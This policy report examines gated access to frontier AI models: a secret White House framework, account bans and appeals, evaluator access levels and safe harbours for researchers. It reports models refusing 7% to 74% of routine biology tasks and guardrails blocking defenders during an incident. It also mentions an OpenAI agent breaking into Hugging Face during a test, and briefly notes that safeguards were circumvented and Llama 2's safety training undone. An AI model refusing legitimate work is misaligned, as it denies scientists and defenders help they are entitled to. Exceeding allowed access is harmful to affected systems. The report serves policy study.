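In June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order that asks for a framework in which AI companies work with the US government "to select trusted partners that will have early access" to the most capable models, as quoted in *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*.

The government finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the public and much of the industry did not know which models it covers, what thresholds it uses or who the trusted partners are. A person familiar with the government's briefing told her that it had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify. The Information's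 *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* says membership may be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

Open-weight models seem to be outside the framework. This could help their developers, who avoid a review of up to 30 days before each release. It could also hurt them if customers see reviewed models as government-approved and all others as risky. Nolan found that smaller companies were worried about this. It is too early to know which effect is larger.

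In September, 28 organisations that rarely agree, including the consumer group Public Citizen and the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked the president to publish the White House AI framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some parts may need to stay confidential, but argues that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies. Semafor reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy has also sued to obtain the framework under freedom of information law.

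The government disputes that it controls access. Quartz (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies". The Center for American Progress doubts that these choices were voluntary, because OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 just after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. A company in that position has a strong incentive to agree to a request, so the lack of a formal approval process may make little practical difference, except that decisions are harder to challenge because a rejected firm may have no written ruling to appeal.

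### Customers who can be cut off

The June order against Anthropic showed how quickly foreign customers can lose a model. The research firm Gartner said it was the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). Security professionals argued in an open letter that taking the best tools from defenders while adversaries advanced was itself dangerous (Newswav, *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban*).

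The ban ended within three weeks, but Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department can withdraw access again when it sees fit. At the start of July, the European Commission had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber but was still negotiating for Mythos. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that questions about who may use these models are quietly moving from open politics into national security.

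Customers can protect themselves against losing access to a gated model by keeping an alternative ready. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute, told Axios that Chinese models, especially open ones, will be an attractive back-up for some uses. This could weaken gates elsewhere. If a hospital or bank adopts an open-weight model for this reason, the model's developer gains income, experience and outside contributors. These may improve the next version for every user, including people whom gated services turned away. Nobody has measured this effect, but it should be larger when a gate is unpredictable than when it is stable.

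### The developers' case, and appeals

Developers have a reasonable argument for choosing their first users. If a model can find thousands of unknown software flaws, giving it to the makers of widely used software protects far more people than giving it to the same number of random applicants. Anthropic also argues that strict limits can speed up access for everyone else. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

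OpenAI puts more emphasis on broad access. Its researcher Fouad Matin told Axios that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. The first organisations listed in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) include open-source security teams as well as large companies. Any programme with an approval step still gives approved organisations an advantage over the rest, but a fast, broad programme gives them less of a head start.

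The right to appeal matters more as the number of decisions grows. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

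In both periods, about 3.5% of banned users appealed, but the share of appeals that succeeded tripled. Anthropic may have become more willing to correct mistakes, or may have made more of them. The 42,000 overturned bans are less than 0.4% of all bans, though this understates the error rate if many wrongly banned people never appealed. Many of the other accounts probably belonged to resellers and spammers, who had less reason to appeal.

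Applicants to special programmes can have fewer rights than ordinary customers. The rules of Anthropic's AI for Science programme, which gives researchers free use of its models, make all judging decisions "final and binding". Such terms are normal for a grant, but they would be a more serious problem if they governed access to a model that a scientist could not get anywhere else.

### What researchers can do without the weights

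How much gating limits research depends on what the researcher wants to learn. Researchers can use an API to measure a model's answers, but not to examine how the model produces them.

| Research task | Ordinary API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Measure answers, errors and refusals | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat a study years later | Only if the developer keeps the same version running | Yes, from a saved copy |
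| Study the model's internal activity | No | Yes |
| Test whether retraining removes safeguards | Only if the developer offers retraining | Yes |
| Test the developer's filters and account monitoring | Yes | No, because they run on the developer's servers |

Because Meta had published the weights of Llama 2, Lermen and colleagues could show how cheaply someone can undo a model's safety training. Outsiders could not have run the same experiment on a model whose developer did not allow retraining. But someone who has only the weights can't learn how well a company detects and bans hackers, so researchers need access to both open and gated models.

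There are intermediate options. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send questions and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access includes the model's full internal activity and the ability to retrain it. A developer can provide many of the grey-box and white-box tools through its own servers, so an evaluator can use them without having a copy of the model file.

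More access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability. A safeguard may make a model refuse a question it could otherwise answer, so an outsider testing only the public version may wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability. Evaluators also need time to find such errors and repeat their tests. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the longest assessments that Charnock and colleagues describe take more than 20 working days.

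Government gates could shorten that time further. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the Trump administration wanted to examine new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute did. If an American review takes 30 days and the company releases the model soon afterwards, British testers may have little time to find problems. The institute has found ways round the safeguards of every system it has tested, so less testing time would harm safety as well as research.

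Even invited evaluators may control very little. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 African projects that evaluated AI. When African teams designed the tests but did not control the computers, funding or model access, they were at most partly independent. In a 2025 exercise run by an international network of government institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record that they ran any of the models. The sample is small and includes only projects with good public documentation, so it does not show how common the problem is.

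### Legitimate work that models refuse

The burden on biologists is easier to measure. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that models refused 7% to 74% of routine research tasks, depending on the model, and 1% to 62% of tasks that the company had designed to look like threats. When asked to do the work directly, models refused legitimate research more often than the made-up threats. LatchBio sells software to biologists and benefits from fewer refusals, but the filtering in this test was plainly not very precise.

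*RefusalBench* (2026) found refusals of biological research prompts concentrated at Anthropic, where the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high as at the other providers. The study compared the services as customers receive them, so the difference could come from the models themselves or from filters around them. Either way, a blocked scientist can try another provider, as can anyone with worse intentions.

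Even a fairly good filter will mostly stop legitimate users when attackers are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask about a sensitive topic is malicious, and a filter stops 60% of malicious users and 5% of legitimate users. It would stop about 830 legitimate users for each malicious one. Cutting its false alarms by 85% would reduce that number to about 125.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology filter and reported that, in its tests, the model passed about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker one. Patients and students benefited most, because Fable still would not help with professional research in virology, toxicology or drug design. Anthropic has since started a Life Sciences Verification Program to give professionals more permissive access, including to Mythos.

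Admission can depend on where a scientist works. OpenAI's *Trusted access for life sciences* requires a verifiable organisational affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. In the forum post *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a user who identifies with academic researchers in Brazil complains that this favours selected institutions and that ordinary academics get blanket refusals. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a scientist working on a vaccine for Lassa fever, a disease found mainly in West Africa, worries that global rules may burden some researchers more than others. These are individual accounts, but an affiliation check would probably burden researchers unequally, because a reviewer can verify a famous university more easily than a small laboratory.

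Defenders have had similar trouble. *When guardrails go wrong* reports that when an OpenAI agent accidentally broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test, guardrails stopped other closed models from helping with the defence, and defenders used an open model instead. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* also describes limits that hinder legitimate network defenders. A defender can't wait two days for approval during an attack, so vetting works best for people who know in advance that they will need access.

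Many small open-source projects have one or two volunteers and no security team to apply for access to restricted models. They may never use such a model, yet they receive security reports from those who do, and Anthropic's own figures show that the projects' repairs have fallen far behind. Giving the volunteers access would not by itself solve this. They would probably gain more from reports that include a tested fix, or from money to pay someone to install it.

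### Suspended accounts and safe harbours

Researchers who test a gated model without permission risk losing access to it. Testing safeguards means asking for things the rules prohibit, and a company's systems may not distinguish a tester from an attacker. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes researchers whose accounts were suspended without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. One co-author, the artist Reid Southen, lost access to the image generator Midjourney while investigating whether it reproduced copyrighted film scenes.

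The group also reports that some researchers chose safer topics or shared their findings only with friends, and that others believed knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to join its researcher access programme. These observations came from informal discussions among the co-authors and their colleagues, and no survey seems to have measured how many researchers have given up a project for such reasons. A survey would need to include people who never applied, since company records don't include them.

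Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue people who test a system in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour protects their accounts from suspension. Companies could provide it by letting universities or nonprofits decide which researchers qualify, or by offering a transparent appeal after a suspension.

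Progress has been slow. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with outside security testers, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop reports that companies adopting it promise to refrain from legal action and to support researchers if someone else sues them over authorised work.

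A promise not to sue covers the legal half of the proposal better than the technical half, because it does not by itself keep a researcher's account open. It is also optional, and HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* explains that a business can protect ordinary security research without protecting AI research. No company can waive criminal law, so an American researcher still can't legally test whether a model produces sexual images of children.

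Access programmes help the researchers they admit. Under Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, verified heads of university and nonprofit laboratories can add their teams to a plan, and any researcher can apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. But credits are a weak basis for independent criticism, because a laboratory that depends on them may hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses the provider, even if nobody threatens to take the credits away.

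### Designs that may cost less

**Independent vetting** would address the conflict of interest most directly. If universities or nonprofits approved researchers, a developer could not easily exclude its critics, and security firms would not have to apply to a competitor. The approvers would need to accept people without a famous employer to avoid reproducing the present bias. Adding approvers would also create more opportunities for leaks, such as the one in which a contractor exposed Mythos. Independent vetting is therefore better suited to safety testing and ordinary biology than to the few most dangerous capabilities.

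**Published criteria** have a much smaller downside. Anthropic already publishes the requirements for its cyber tiers, including how long a decision should take. Publication could help impostors prepare better applications, but some evidence, such as a registration number or past work, is hard to fake even for someone who knows it will be checked. The White House could likewise publish its definitions and appeal procedure while keeping its tests of dangerous abilities secret.

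Time limits would keep a gate from remaining after it has stopped being useful. A gate prevents much less harm by skilled hackers once freely available models catch up, but the paperwork, refusals and commercial advantages do not shrink at the same rate. A developer could set a review date for each restriction and remove the restriction then unless tests showed that freely available models still lacked the capability. A restriction could lapse because nobody ran the tests, so someone has to be responsible for running them.

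Gates on single capabilities, like those on Claude Fable 5.2, don't affect most users, and they hinder competition and research much less than reserving the whole model for vetted organisations. But a carelessly drawn boundary can exclude a whole science, as Fable's first biology filter showed. Outsiders can test where the boundary lies. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* uses 144 harmless biology prompts that models should always answer, and 149 that they should answer only for verified researchers. Publishing scores on both sets would make it harder for a company to look safe by refusing everything.

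Developers can give safety testers deeper access without handing over the model's weights. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, records of everything an evaluator does, and secure rooms for the most sensitive documents. Auditors in other industries already work this way. These measures take up the developer's staff time, which is a more serious obstacle for a small company than for Anthropic or OpenAI. A guaranteed period of access to one fixed version of the model may be as valuable to evaluators as more tools, because other researchers can repeat the test and the developer can't as easily end the work when it dislikes the results.
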